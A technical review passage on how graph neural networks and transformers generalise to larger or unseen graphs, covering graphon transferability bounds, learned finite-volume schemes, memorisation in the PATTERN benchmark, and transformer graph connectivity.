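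Compatibility alone does not ensure that a model carries over to graphs of other sizes. For example, duplication leaves the average squared entry of the adjacency matrix unchanged, but this average can differ between graph sequences that converge to the same graphon. It equals 0.25 on complete graphs where every entry is 0.5, but stays close to 0.5 on growing Erdős–Rényi graphs with p = 0.5, because their entries are 0 or 1. When Levin and colleagues ran untrained networks on these two sequences, a compatible but discontinuous network did not approach the same limit on both. *Higher-Order Graphon Neural Networks* (2025) reports a similar effect in a more powerful class of models, whose outputs converged as random graphs grew, but not to the value for the graphon.

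Transferability leads to a bound on size generalisation. Let N be the number of training examples, all of size n. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|training loss − expected loss in the limit| ≤ c · (r(N) + W₁(μ, μₙ)) + M · √(2 log 2 · r(N)² + 2 log(1/δ)/N)

Here c grows with the Lipschitz constants of the loss and the trained network, and M is the largest possible loss. The term r(N) shrinks as N grows, but more slowly if the data are more varied. The term W₁(μ, μₙ) measures how far samples of size n are from the limit objects they come from. This last term shrinks with larger training graphs, but not with more of them.

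### Experiments at 9 to 40 times the training size

Levin and colleagues tested whether a network does better on large inputs when its aggregation matches the task. The networks in each experiment had roughly the same number of weights.

| Task | Training size | Largest test size | Most accurate on large inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information of a distribution, from sampled points | 500 points | 4,500 points | Mean |
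| Largest distance of any point from the origin | 20 points | 200 points | Maximum |
| Density of triangles around each node, weighted by node features | 50 nodes | 2,000 nodes | A network designed to be continuous |
| Dissimilarity of two 3D shapes | 20 points | 500 points | Averages over pairs of points |

In the first task, all three set networks (sum, mean and maximum) made similar predictions on sets of 500 points. At 4,500 points, the sum is about nine times as large as any in training, and the sum network's outputs grew very large. This also happened in the second task, where the maximum network did best and the mean network came second.

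On the triangle task, an incompatible network diverged on large graphs. The message-passing network provably transfers, but it was less accurate than the continuous network because it isn't expressive enough to compute the answer. One version of the task is easier than it looks because its edge weights and node features are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, so the right answer at a node approaches 1/32 of that node's own feature as the graph grows. The other version uses block models with 10 to 20 groups, where the answer depends on the wiring, and the continuous network was the most accurate there too.

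### Whether training finds a model that transfers

Maehara and NT (2021), in *Learning on Random Balls is Sufficient for Estimating (Some) Graph Parameters*, distinguish two claims about size generalisation. The approximation-theoretic claim is that some model built from small graphs is accurate on large ones. The learning-theoretic claim is a bound on the error of a trained model.

The proof of the first claim covers every property that an algorithm can estimate from a fixed number of random nodes and neighbours, whatever the size of the graph. Triangle density qualifies, but the number of nodes, the maximum degree and connectivity don't. The model constructed in the proof is a lookup table that stores the right answer for each graph in a finite set, chosen so that every possible graph is close to one in the set. The proof therefore gives no reason to expect a neural network to learn the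 same thing.

For the second claim, they bound the error on large graphs by the training error on small ones, plus twice the distance between the two distributions, plus a term of order ε. The bound holds for any function that changes slowly enough with distance, provided one such function is accurate at both sizes. But it requires a number of training graphs triply exponential in 1/ε. For graphs drawn from a graphon, the small graphs must also have 2^O(1/ε²) nodes to bring the distance below ε. If the constant in the exponent is 1 and ε = 0.1, that is about 10³⁰ nodes.

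The bound of Levin and colleagues is similarly conditional because it depends on the trained network's Lipschitz constant. Training can still end at one of the bad solutions that fit every training graph. If that solution's output changes steeply between familiar and unfamiliar graphs, its Lipschitz constant is large and the bound is weak.

### Learning heat flow from two cells

A stronger guarantee is possible when the network is small and its structure matches the task. Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem (2025), in *Automated discovery of finite volume schemes using Graph Neural Networks*, train a network to predict how heat spreads over a mesh. Each cell of the mesh is a node, and an edge joins cells that share a side. The correct answers come from the finite-volume method, a standard numerical scheme, which updates a cell's temperature T by

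T + (Δt/V) Σ α(A/δ)(T′ − T) + Δt·S

The sum is over neighbouring cells, whose temperatures are T′. V is the cell's area, A the length of the side it shares with a neighbour, δ the distance between their centres, α the material's diffusivity, S a heat source and Δt the time step.

The training graphs have only two cells each. If a one-layer network has an error below ε at every node of these graphs, then its error at every node of any mesh is below

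ε(4 + 4/Δt + 𝒩)

where 𝒩 is the largest number of neighbours a cell can have. With triangular cells and Δt = 0.01, the factor is 407, so a training error of 0.00001 guarantees an error below about 0.004 for one time step. This holds even though a cell with three neighbours has a pattern that never occurs in training.

The model can carry over to graphs of other sizes because the correct rule is local and identical at every cell, and a single layer can compute it exactly. Each edge already carries α(A/δ)(T′ − T) as its input, and the architecture multiplies the sum by Δt/V, so the network only has to add the terms. It does this correctly if every weight is 1 and every bias is 0. It has no spare weights that could respond to an unfamiliar number of neighbours. The temperatures must also stay within a fixed range, because any error in a weight is multiplied by the temperature.

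Nerem and colleagues have a comparable result for one step of the Bellman–Ford algorithm. Their simplest network has five parameters, and its nonlinearities allow only four linear functions on the training inputs. Eight chains of one or two edges are enough to cover these cases and determine the parameters, so a small error on the chains implies a small error on every graph.

For deeper networks, Garnier and colleagues add a penalty η for each nonzero weight. Their theorem requires a total loss below ε, with ε smaller than η. No useful network can satisfy this as stated, because a single nonzero weight adds η to the loss. They presumably mean a loss within ε of its minimum, which is the condition in the shortest-path theorem. Their experiment does support the idea. They trained two-layer networks on 100 two-cell graphs and tested them on 100 meshes of about 300 cells. The networks fitted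 the training data with or without an L1 penalty, but only those with the penalty were accurate on the meshes and over 50 successive time steps.

In a harder version, the network received the raw temperatures, lengths and areas. A search for simple formulas that matched the trained network recovered the finite-volume rule, including the factors A/δ and Δt/V. This result is difficult to explain from the training set as described, because all its cells are identical triangles. If A, δ and V never vary, the data can't determine how the answer depends on them.

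### Learning from one large graph

Many node-level tasks offer only one training graph, such as a single social network. The usual theory, as Ayday, Sabanayagam and Ghoshdastidar (2026) describe it in *Different Statistical Perspectives for Understanding Generalisation in Graph Neural Networks*, then assumes that the test nodes belong to the same graph. Keriven and Viegas (2026), in *A theory of inductive node-level generalization from a single large graph*, instead ask how well a network trained on one labelled graph will do on new graphs. They bound the gap between its error and the best achievable error by

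2 × transferability error + 2 × estimation error + approximation error

The transferability error is the difference between a network's expected error at the training size and its expected error in the limit of large graphs. The estimation error arises because the training graph is only one random sample from the graphs of that size. The approximation error remains if no network of the chosen type can express the best predictor. The estimation and approximation terms also appear in ordinary learning theory, but the transferability term is new.

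They work out these terms for random graphs in which each node has a hidden position and edges depend on these positions, as in a graphon. For a graph convolutional network, a common message-passing model that normalises by degree, the transferability error is at most of order 1/√(average degree). The average degree must grow at least as fast as log n. If it grows only that fast, both the transferability and estimation bounds shrink like 1/√(log n), which is 0.38 for a thousand nodes and 0.27 for a million. The bound for a model that takes the maximum over neighbours can shrink even more slowly. If positions have ten dimensions, halving that bound requires more than a thousand times as many nodes.

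In this model, each node's label depends only on its own hidden position, so if the positions are known, the best predictor doesn't use the edges. That may be reasonable for predicting a person's interests from a social network. But it describes a power grid poorly, because removing a line changes the correct voltages even if every node stays the same.

### Sparse networks and different limits

Graphon theory suits dense graphs, where the number of edges grows like n² for n nodes. In a road network, a junction joins about as many streets in a large city as in a small one, so the number of edges grows only like n and the density tends to zero. As they grow, a ring and a graph where every node has three neighbours both converge to the graphon that is zero everywhere, although they are wired differently. A bound of order 1/√(average degree) doesn't shrink as such networks grow, because their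 average degree stays about the same.

Rescaling the edges helps if the average degree still grows. *Zero-Shot Size Transfer for Neural ODEs on Sparse Random Graphs* (2026) trained models of how node states change on 16-node graphs and ran them on graphs of up to 1,024 nodes. On dense graphs, accuracy did not drop noticeably at larger sizes. On sparse graphs, the effect of removing edges depended on the graphon, but it weakened as the graphs grew. For three of the four graphons, "sparse" meant keeping a share n^(−1/2) of the edges, where n is the number of nodes, so the average degree still rose about eightfold between 16 and 1,024 nodes.

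For graphs with a fixed average degree, other kinds of limit are more useful. *Graph Neural Networks Are Not Continuous Across Graph Resolutions* (2026) describes one based on graphops, which represent a large sparse graph as a mathematical operator. *Looped GNNs Beyond Fixed Depth* (2026) lists further results for graphs sampled from smooth surfaces, including one for graph transformers. Another approach, for graphs with bounded degree, compares the neighbourhoods of randomly chosen nodes and treats two graphs as similar if the same neighbourhoods occur in both with similar frequency. This brings the theory close to the d-pattern account. Maehara and NT point out that many very large real networks have power-law degrees, so their hubs exceed the degree bound. They avoid this problem by sampling a fixed number of neighbours at each step. Keriven and Viegas leave such networks, called scale-free,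 as an open problem.

Even a dense test graph may come from a different graphon than the training graphs. Suppose a message-passing network is trained on Erdős–Rényi graphs with p = 0.3, then tested on graphs with two equal groups, where the edge probability is 0.5 within a group and 0.1 across groups. In both cases, each node is joined to about 30% of the others. If the network divides by n and all nodes start with identical features, its outputs are therefore almost the same in both cases, and the difference vanishes as the graphs grow. But the triangle density is 0.027 in the Erdős–Rényi graphs and 0.035 in the two-group graphs. A network that has learned to output 0.027 will be about 23% too low on the two-group graphs, however large they are.

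## Benchmark scores that rest on memorised structures

Test graphs can all be new and still contain large pieces that a model saw in training. *PATTERN Can Be Solved from Memory* (Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi, 2026) showed that this happens in PATTERN, a benchmark on which at least 37 papers from 2024 to 2026 report scores. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi retrained five published networks and found that four depended on having seen the same small graphs in training. The two with the highest scores did worst when new small graphs replaced the familiar ones.

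### The PATTERN benchmark

In the PATTERN dataset from *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks* (2020), a model must identify which nodes of a graph belong to a pattern. Each of the 14,000 graphs combines a host and a pattern. The host comes from a stochastic block model with five groups of 5 to 34 nodes, where the edge probability is 0.5 within a group and 0.35 across groups. The pattern is a random graph of 6 to 34 nodes with edge probability 0.5. The generator gives every node one of three feature values at random, joins each pattern node to each host node with probability 0.5, and shuffles the nodes.

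The generator draws a new host for every graph, but only 100 patterns in total. Each pattern goes into 100 training graphs, 20 validation graphs and 20 test graphs, always with the same internal edges and node features. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi confirmed this on the released files by cutting out the nodes labelled as pattern in every graph and computing their canonical form, a description that doesn't depend on node order. The training files contained exactly 100 forms, and every validation and test graph contained one of them.

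The score is class-weighted accuracy, the average of the accuracy on pattern nodes and the accuracy on host nodes. Pattern nodes make up 17.6% of the test nodes, so labelling every node as host is right for 82.4% of the nodes but scores only 50%.

Researchers often treat PATTERN scores as evidence of a general ability. *B-cos GNNs* (2026) uses the benchmark to test whether a model can discern local topological structures in dense graphs. *Plain Transformers Can be Powerful Graph Learners* (2025) introduces PPGT, which had the best average score on PATTERN and four other datasets, and takes these results as evidence that the model is effective for general graph learning. A PATTERN score is weak evidence of either ability if a model can achieve it by recognising 100 familiar graphs.

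### Solving the test from memory

Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi wrote a lookup procedure to test how well memorisation alone could perform. It collects the 100 patterns from the training labels, then searches each test graph for an exact copy of one of them, with the same edges, gaps between edges and node features. It tries the largest patterns first and stops at the first copy with 14 nodes or more. If there is none, it picks the largest copy it found. The lookup has no trained parameters and uses nothing from the generator's code.

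Large patterns are easy to identify because they almost never occur by chance. By a rough estimate, a typical host contains about 7 accidental copies of a given 10-node pattern, but only 2 × 10⁻⁸ of a given 14-node pattern. The lookup found exactly the right nodes in 99.7% of test graphs whose pattern has at least 14 nodes. Its overall score on the official test split was 96.6%, about 7 points above the best published result in the comparison. On graphs with new patterns it scored 50.6%, about the same as labelling every node as host.

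Most of the lookup's errors come from small patterns, where several copies in the graph may each look like the planted one. A second procedure, the likelihood matcher, handles small patterns better by using the generator's probabilities. For each copy, it estimates how much more likely the whole graph would be if that copy were the planted pattern than if every node belonged to the host. The matcher scored 99.2%.

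Neither procedure is a practical replacement for a neural network. The lookup takes about 41 seconds of computing time per graph, while one of the retrained networks takes 14 milliseconds on a graphics processor. But the scores show that the training files contain nearly everything needed to solve the official test.

### Detecting a pattern without having seen it

Even when a pattern is unfamiliar, node degrees help distinguish its nodes from the host's. In a graph with a host of five 20-node groups and a 20-node pattern, a pattern node has 59.5 neighbours on average, because its edge probability is 0.5 everywhere. A host node has 47.5, because its edge probability to the other four groups is only 0.35. Logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, scores 85.2% on the official test using only a node's degree and the size of its graph, and 86.6% with statistics about the nodes up to two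 edges away.

Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi also estimated the best score possible without knowing the patterns. Their pattern-blind predictor uses the edge probabilities and group sizes from the generator's code, but not the 100 patterns. It treats the pattern as a sixth group in the block model. It starts from a rough assignment of nodes to groups, then repeatedly reassigns each node at random, with probabilities that depend on the node's edges and the current groups. The share of time a node spends in the sixth group is the predictor's estimate of the probability that the node belongs to the pattern.

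The predictor scores 86.8% on the official test and 86.4% on new patterns. It is an approximation, so the best possible score could be somewhat higher. However, the two-hop regression, a completely different method, scores within about a tenth of a point of it on new patterns. Estimating the generator's values from the training graphs instead of reading them from the code also changes the predictor's score by only about a tenth of a point.

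In the comparison, no score up to 2023 is more than 0.4 points above 86.8%. Three later models score clearly higher: CKGConv (88.7%), GRASS (89.2%) and PPGT (89.8%). They might be better at detecting patterns in general, or they might have memorised the 100 patterns. The official test can't distinguish between these two explanations.

### Five networks on new patterns

The retrained networks included GatedGCN-PE, a message-passing network with positional encodings, and two graph transformers, GRIT and PPGT. They also included CKGConv, which uses a form of graph convolution, and GRASS, which combines attention with randomly added edges. Each network was trained three or four times on the official data, with its released settings and a different random seed each time.

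Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi then generated three test sets of 500 graphs each, all with new hosts. The familiar set contains the training patterns. In the fresh set, every graph has its own new pattern. The size-matched set also has new patterns, but each has the same number of nodes as the pattern in the corresponding familiar graph. The drop in the last column is the familiar score minus the size-matched score.

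| | Official test (%) | Familiar set (%) | Fresh set (%) | Drop at matched size (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPGT | 90.7 | 90.5 | 82.4 | 8.1 |
| GRASS | 90.4 | 90.2 | 81.9 | 8.1 |
| CKGConv | 88.5 | 88.2 | 84.5 | 3.4 |
| GRIT | 87.2 | 87.0 | 85.7 | 1.1 |
| GatedGCN-PE | 86.7 | 86.6 | 86.2 | 0.4 |
| Pattern-blind predictor | 86.8 | 86.5 | 86.4 | 0.1 |
| Two-hop logistic regression | 86.6 | 86.3 | 86.3 | 0.0 |
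| Lookup | 96.6 | 96.9 | 50.6 | not given |

Of the five networks, PPGT and GRASS rank highest on the official test but lowest on fresh patterns, while GatedGCN-PE moves from last to first. The two-hop regression beats every run of all five networks on the fresh patterns, but leads GatedGCN-PE by only about 0.1 points.

PPGT and GRASS end up 4.0 and 4.5 points below the pattern-blind predictor. A network that had learned to detect patterns in general, and also to recognise familiar ones, should lose only the benefit of that recognition when the patterns are new. These two seem either to have lost some general detection ability by memorising patterns, or to be misled by their memory on new ones. The experiments don't show what happens inside the networks. The networks also rank the nodes worse than the predictor does, so a badly placed decision threshold doesn't explain the gap. Their ROC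 AUC, the probability that a random pattern node gets a higher score than a random host node, is between 89.2% and 91.5% on the fresh set, against 94.0% for the predictor.

The exact size of the drop is less certain. The retrained GRASS and PPGT models scored about a point higher on the official test than their published averages, so the drop for the published models might be different. The PPGT run closest to the published score still scored 6.4 points lower on the fresh set than on the familiar set. Five networks are also a small sample, and three of them (GRIT, CKGConv and PPGT) come from one line of research.

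### Isolating reuse as the cause

On the familiar set, all five networks score within about 0.3 points of their official results, although every host is new. This rules out unintended differences between the newly generated graphs and the official ones as the explanation for the drop. Matching pattern size changes each network's drop by at most about half a point, so pattern size isn't the cause either.

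In another test, which used only official graphs, Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi removed 20 of the 100 patterns from CKGConv's training and validation data. They tried two different sets of 20 and trained two networks for each. On official test graphs with the removed patterns, the four networks scored 3.3 to 5.1 points lower than CKGConv trained on all 100 patterns, and 2.4 to 2.8 points lower than the pattern-blind predictor.

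They then changed the training data but kept CKGConv's architecture and training settings. In one version, every training and validation graph had its own new pattern. In another, the graphs reused a library of 100 new patterns, just as PATTERN reuses its own. They repeated the second version with three separate libraries. The ranges below cover three runs.

| CKGConv's training patterns | Official test (%) | Test graphs with the library's patterns (%) | Fresh set (%) |
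|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 official patterns | 88.3–88.8 | not given | 84.3–84.7 |
| A library of 100 new patterns | 84.5–85.2 | 88.2–89.0 | 84.0–84.9 |
| A new pattern in every graph | 86.8 | 86.7–86.9 | 86.4–86.5 |
| Pattern-blind predictor, for comparison | 86.8 | 86.7–87.0 | 86.4 |

CKGConv beats the predictor only on patterns it was trained on. When trained on a different pattern library, it scores below the predictor even on the official test, whose patterns are then new to it. When every training graph contains a new pattern, it matches the predictor on every test, so the architecture can learn to detect unfamiliar patterns.

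Some of the damage comes from how long the networks train. Researchers usually keep the version of a network that scores best on the validation graphs. If those graphs contain the training patterns, memorising the patterns raises the validation score, so this practice favours longer training. The versions kept came from epochs 119 to 190 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) with reused patterns, but from epochs 38 to 61 with new ones. On the official test, the library-trained networks reached about 86.8% early in training, the same as the predictor, and then got worse. They apparently learned general detection first and lost part of it later. Training length doesn't explain all of the damage, because at the epochs chosen for the networks trained on new patterns, the library-trained networks were already 0.4 to 1.2 points behind.

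These retraining experiments tested only CKGConv. The evidence for GRASS, PPGT and GRIT is their drop in performance on new patterns, which is large for GRASS and PPGT but much smaller for GRIT.

### CLUSTER and Minesweeper

Two other benchmarks provide a contrast because their generators don't plant the same structure in different graphs. CLUSTER, from the same collection as PATTERN, also uses a stochastic block model. Each graph has six groups, and one node in each group has features that identify its group. The task is to assign the other nodes to groups. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi used the generator's probabilities to infer the groups without any training and scored 82.3%, with a 95% interval from 81.5% to 83.0%. The best published score, 81.6%, lies inside that interval.

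The CLUSTER results fit the memory explanation in another way. On PATTERN, the published scores of GRASS and PPGT are 2.0 and 2.6 points above GRIT's 87.2%. On CLUSTER, which has no patterns to memorise, that lead disappears, with GRIT and PPGT both scoring 80.0% and GRASS 79.5%.

The Minesweeper benchmark is a single grid of 100 by 100 cells, based on the computer game. A fifth of the cells hold mines, half show how many of their neighbours do (up to 5), and the model has to find the mines. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi inferred them without training by repeatedly redrawing narrow strips of the board so that every visible count stayed correct. Averaging the resulting probabilities gave a ROC AUC of 99.86%, against 99.55% for the best published model.

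The Minesweeper figure comes from only four of the eight planned sampling chains, because the others didn't run in the time available. The four chains hadn't converged, and individually they scored between 99.11% and 99.58%. Their combined score is still a real result on this board, because the method used only the visible counts and the generator's rules. But the training and test cells all belong to one board, so neither this score nor the published ones measure how well a model would do on another board.

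No published score on CLUSTER or Minesweeper is higher than the score achievable by inferring the labels from the process that generated the data, so memorisation isn't needed to explain the scores. The models might still fail on new graphs, but nobody has retrained them on these two benchmarks to test this.

### The official task and a reporting protocol

*Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks* describes the PATTERN task as finding "a fixed graph pattern P embedded in larger graphs G", and the official test measures that. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi do not say that PATTERN is broken. Recognising a known structure in new surroundings can be useful, as when a chemist searches new molecules for a known group of atoms. But the score is not evidence that a model can find structures it has never seen.

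They propose that papers report the official score together with the same trained network's scores on the familiar and size-matched sets. The difference between the last two measures how much the network depends on its training patterns. Papers should also report the scores of the lookup, the two-hop regression and the pattern-blind predictor, and the spread across training seeds. If new graphs can't be generated, holding some patterns out of training gives a weaker version of the test. Anyone who claims that a model recognises unseen patterns should also use new patterns in validation, because validation is used to choose which version of the network to keep.

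The protocol also requires papers to define the metric, since the choice of metric can change the score substantially. If the pattern-blind predictor labels a node as pattern only when the probability is above one half, the same labels give a class-weighted accuracy of 81.1% and a plain accuracy of 91.0%. Only 9 of the 37 papers use a name for the metric that makes clear it weights the two classes equally.

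Fresh patterns expose memorisation better than they rank good detectors. No method scored more than about 0.1 points above the pattern-blind predictor on them, so they do little to distinguish a better architecture. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi suggest drawing patterns from a family with some common structure, so that a model could learn that structure and then be tested on new members of the family.

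### Memory, shortcuts and missing neighbourhood patterns

A memorised structure is a particular graph that helps only where it occurs again, while a shortcut is a rule that can work on any graph that shares the relevant feature with the training graphs, even if nothing else matches. Degree is a shortcut in PATTERN if the aim is to recognise structure. The regression on degree and graph size scores 85.2% on the official test and 85.0% on fresh patterns, because the generator gives pattern nodes extra neighbours in both.

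Replacing the patterns therefore shows whether a model memorised them, but not whether it relies on node degree as a shortcut. To weaken this shortcut, Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi suggest joining pattern nodes to the host with probability 0.38, the average edge probability inside the host. In the example with a 100-node host and a 20-node pattern, pattern nodes would then average 47.5 neighbours and host nodes about 45, instead of 59.5 and 47.5. A model that relied on degree would lose most of its advantage, even if every pattern were familiar.

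The drop on PATTERN also differs from the failures that Yehudai and colleagues trace to missing d-patterns. A node's 2-pattern includes the degrees of all its neighbours, and nodes in these graphs have about 50 neighbours. Because every host is new, almost every node in the official test has a 2-pattern that never occurred in training, but the networks still do well there. The familiar and size-matched sets follow the same distributions of graph size and edge probability, so a shift in average degree can't explain the difference between them.

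Memorising the labels of individual training nodes is a separate problem. *Memorization in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) trained a three-layer graph convolutional network on synthetic graphs and found that this kind of memorisation became rarer as neighbours became more likely to share a label, and disappeared when all neighbours did. Remembering one node's label doesn't help with a different node in a new graph, whereas remembering structures helps on PATTERN because the same structures reappear in its test graphs.

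## Transformers and recurrent models that read a graph as a sequence

Unlike a message-passing network, a transformer or recurrent network has to learn from its training graphs how to use the edges. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on the simple task of deciding whether a path joins two nodes. The transformers had enough layers to solve the task exactly but relied partly on node degrees. Removing some of the training graphs corrected this.

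### Ways of writing a graph as a sequence

The four-node chain 1–2–3–4 can become a sequence in several ways:

| Form | The chain in this form | Length | Arbitrary choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacency rows | 1100, 1110, 0111, 0011 | n rows of n numbers | Node numbers |
| Edge list | 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 | One entry per edge | Node numbers, order of edges, order of the two ends |
| Neighbour list | 1: 2; 2: 1, 3; 3: 2, 4; 4: 3 | Two entries per edge | Node numbers, order of nodes, order of neighbours |
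| Random trails | 1, 2, break, 3 (also linked to 1), 4 | Proportional to the number of edges | Starting points and turns |
| Links along a path | 1–2, then 2–3 | One entry per link | None if the path has a direction |

Ye and colleagues add 1 to each diagonal entry of the graph's adjacency matrix and use each row as a token. The input layer only accepts rows of a fixed length, so a model trained on 20-node graphs can't process a 21-node graph.

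Graphs are usually given to language models as edge lists or neighbour lists. Both contain the same information, but an edge list can scatter one node's edges across the whole text. Large graphs also require much more computation in either form. Porras-Valenzuela, Arora and Ribeiro (2026), in *Scaling Graph Reasoning in Language Models with Learnable Graph Positional Encodings*, point out that attention compares all pairs of tokens, so the computation grows with the square of the number of edges. At a fixed density, doubling the number of nodes gives about 4 times as many edges and 16 times as many comparisons. Standard positional encodings also favour tokens that are close together in the text, although closeness in an edge list does not indicate closeness in the graph.

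The order of the list can affect whether a model succeeds. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could find the path from one node to another in chains with depths of up to 1,536. Accuracy fell quickly on long chains, even though each step had only one way to go. When the list followed the order of the path, however, all the models were nearly perfect.

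Random trails remove the original node numbers. *Flatten Graphs as Sequences* (Chen, Krimmel and Borgwardt, 2025) uses them to train a transformer that generates graphs. The method walks at random to unvisited neighbours and restarts elsewhere when there are none left. At each new node, it also lists the links to nodes visited earlier. It numbers nodes in order of first appearance, so the second node of the chain becomes node 1 in the table's trail, which starts there. A trail without the extra links can still cover every edge, but an edge between two early nodes may not appear until much later. Chen and colleagues found that training on such trails did not produce accurate graphs.

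A sample of random walks is shorter than a full list but leaves out the parts of the graph that the walks don't visit. *Evaluating LLMs on Large-Scale Graph Property Estimation* (Maurya and Liu, 2026) uses such samples to fit graphs of up to millions of nodes into a prompt, for tasks that require only estimates. The links along a single path cover even less of the graph, but in a computer network their order has a physical meaning. The RouteNet model processes each data path in such a network with a recurrent network.

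### Two chains and two cliques

Ye and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on a billion Erdős–Rényi graphs with 20 nodes and edge probability 0.08, using each graph once. The model scores every pair of nodes, and a positive score predicts that a path joins them. They measured exact match, the share of graphs on which the model is right about every pair.

Exact match was almost perfect on new graphs from the training distribution but close to zero on graphs made of either two separate ten-node chains or two separate ten-node cliques. Neither an extensive search over training settings nor extra layers helped.

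Exact match is a strict measure. A 20-node graph has 190 pairs, so a model that was independently right on 97% of pairs would get a whole graph right only 0.3% of the time. The models may therefore have been right about most pairs in the chains, although a model that computed connectivity exactly would have made no errors.

A shift in average degree could explain the failure on the cliques, which have an average degree of 9, compared with about 1.5 in training. It doesn't explain the failure on the chains, which have an average degree of 1.8. Neighbourhood patterns missing from training don't explain that failure either, at least for patterns close to each node, because sparse random graphs contain many nodes with one or two neighbours of degree one or two. The chains differ from the training graphs more in the distance between their ends.

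### How far L layers can reach

Attention can carry information much further than message passing, which reaches at most L edges in L layers. Ye and colleagues analyse this in a disentangled transformer, a simplified model in which each layer appends its result to a node's state instead of adding it.

Each node starts with a list of the nodes within one edge of it. In a suitable layer, two nodes attend to each other if their lists overlap, and each adds the other's list to its own. If each list covers nodes up to r edges away, the lists of nodes up to 2r edges apart overlap, and the added list extends r edges further. The reach therefore triples with every layer, to 3, 9 and then 27 edges.

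This amounts to computing powers of the adjacency matrix. Let A be the adjacency matrix with ones on its diagonal. The entry of Aᵏ for nodes i and j counts the walks of k steps between them, where a step may also stay in place. The model's final score is

c₀I + c₁A + c₂A² + … + c_m Aᵐ, with m = 3ᴸ

where I is the identity matrix. With suitable weights, the score for a pair is positive exactly when a path of at most 3ᴸ edges joins the two nodes.

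An L-layer disentangled transformer can therefore be correct on every graph with a diameter of up to 3ᴸ, where the diameter of a disconnected graph means the largest distance within any of its connected parts. Ye and colleagues also proved that, for any non-negative weights, the model fails on some graph with diameter 3ᴸ + 1. They call 3ᴸ the model's capacity.

Trained models had the same limit, even though their weights could be negative. A two-layer model on 24-node graphs was at least 99% accurate for pairs of nodes up to 9 edges apart, and a three-layer model on 64-node graphs for pairs up to 27 edges apart. Neither was reliable for pairs farther apart. A standard two-layer transformer was also reliable only up to 9 edges.

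The ends of a ten-node chain are 9 edges apart, and all nodes in a clique are neighbours. Two layers have enough capacity for both test graphs, so a lack of expressive power does not explain the failure.

### An algorithmic channel and a heuristic channel

Ye and colleagues proved that a layer with non-negative weights treats all numberings of the nodes alike only if its weight matrix has the form

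W = P ⊗ I + Q ⊗ J

J is a matrix of ones, and P and Q are small learned matrices. The symbol ⊗ means that each number in P or Q multiplies a full copy of the matrix to the right of the symbol. Models that started from random weights came close to this form during training without being constrained to it.

The term with I, the algorithmic channel, makes attention depend on which nodes two lists have in common, which produces the matrix powers. The term with J, the heuristic channel, adds up each node's list and multiplies the two sums, whether or not the lists overlap. In the first layer, a node's list sums to its degree plus one, so any two nodes with many neighbours get a high score.

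This is a reasonable guess on random graphs, where well-connected nodes usually belong to the same large part. It fails on two chains, where any two inner nodes score 3 × 3 = 9 whether or not they are in the same chain, and on two cliques, where every pair scores 10 × 10 = 100.

The training graphs determine which channel dominates. In a connected graph whose diameter exceeds the capacity, the algorithmic channel gives the most distant pairs a score of zero even though they are connected. Only the heuristic channel can reduce this error, so training strengthens that channel. In a disconnected graph within capacity, the heuristic channel wrongly predicts paths between separate components, so training weakens it.

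Ye and colleagues observed this in a one-layer model trained on eight-node graphs. Both channels grew for about the first 200 of 10,000 training steps, while the model still had easy pairs to learn. After that, the algorithmic channel kept growing, and the heuristic channel shrank but did not disappear.

They also give conditions under which the heuristic channel vanishes completely. One is that the penalty for false connections outweighs the reward for true ones at the final trained weights. This depends on those weights as well as the data, so nobody can verify it in advance by inspecting the training graphs.

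### Restricting the training graphs

The theory suggests removing every training graph whose diameter exceeds the model's capacity. When Ye and colleagues did this for the one-layer model, which has a capacity of 3, the algorithmic channel's share of the squared weights rose to nearly 100%.

The maximum diameter of the training graphs has to match the model's capacity. With a maximum of 2, the model solved pairs of short chains but failed on slightly longer ones. With a maximum of 4, it did poorly on both. A maximum of 3 gave the best balance, so the model needs graphs at the limit of its capacity but few beyond it. A small share of graphs with larger diameters did no harm, and the model still predicted two chains perfectly as long as the algorithmic channel held more than roughly 90% of the squared weights.

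The restriction also worked on the standard two-layer transformer. When Ye and colleagues trained it on 20-node graphs with diameters of at most 9, it generalised to two chains and two cliques, but the model trained without the restriction failed on both.

The extra variety in the training data caused the problem here, although more varied data is the usual remedy for poor generalisation. However, the restriction doesn't extend the model's reach. A network with a diameter of 100 still needs five layers, because four reach only 81 edges. The tests also cover unseen wiring but not unseen sizes, because the rows have a fixed length.

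### Learning the connections of a single graph

Roy and Saparov (2025), in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, train a transformer to answer whether a directed path leads from one node to another, given only the two node names and not the graph. The training and test examples are different pairs from the same graph. The experiment therefore doesn't test an unseen topology, but it does show which structures a transformer can infer from examples.

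On a two-dimensional grid of 100 nodes, with edges running in one direction along each axis, test accuracy approached 100%. On ten separate chains with 100 nodes in total, it stayed near 80%, and larger models did no better. With 50 nodes, it was about 60%, which is lower than a model would score by always answering "no", because at least two-thirds of the test pairs are unconnected.

Roy and Saparov attribute the difference to geometry. On a grid, a model can give each node coordinates, and a path from u to v exists exactly when no coordinate of v is smaller than that of u. They argue that separate chains don't fit as easily into a few dimensions. But two dimensions are enough for any number of chains. For A→B→C and D→E→F, these coordinates work:

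| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Second coordinate | 4 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Both coordinates increase along a chain, while moving from one chain to the other always increases one coordinate and decreases the other. The number of dimensions therefore can't explain why chains are harder, although such coordinates may still be harder to learn during training.

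Roy and Saparov also offer a more convincing explanation, a shortage of examples. Ten chains of five nodes contain only 60 connected pairs that are more than one edge apart, and the test set takes up to 40 of them. Accuracy was close to 100% when ten chains had 200 or more nodes in total, and when one or five chains had 100 nodes in total. So transformers can learn connectivity on disconnected chains if the chains are long enough.

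### Language models tuned on graph problems

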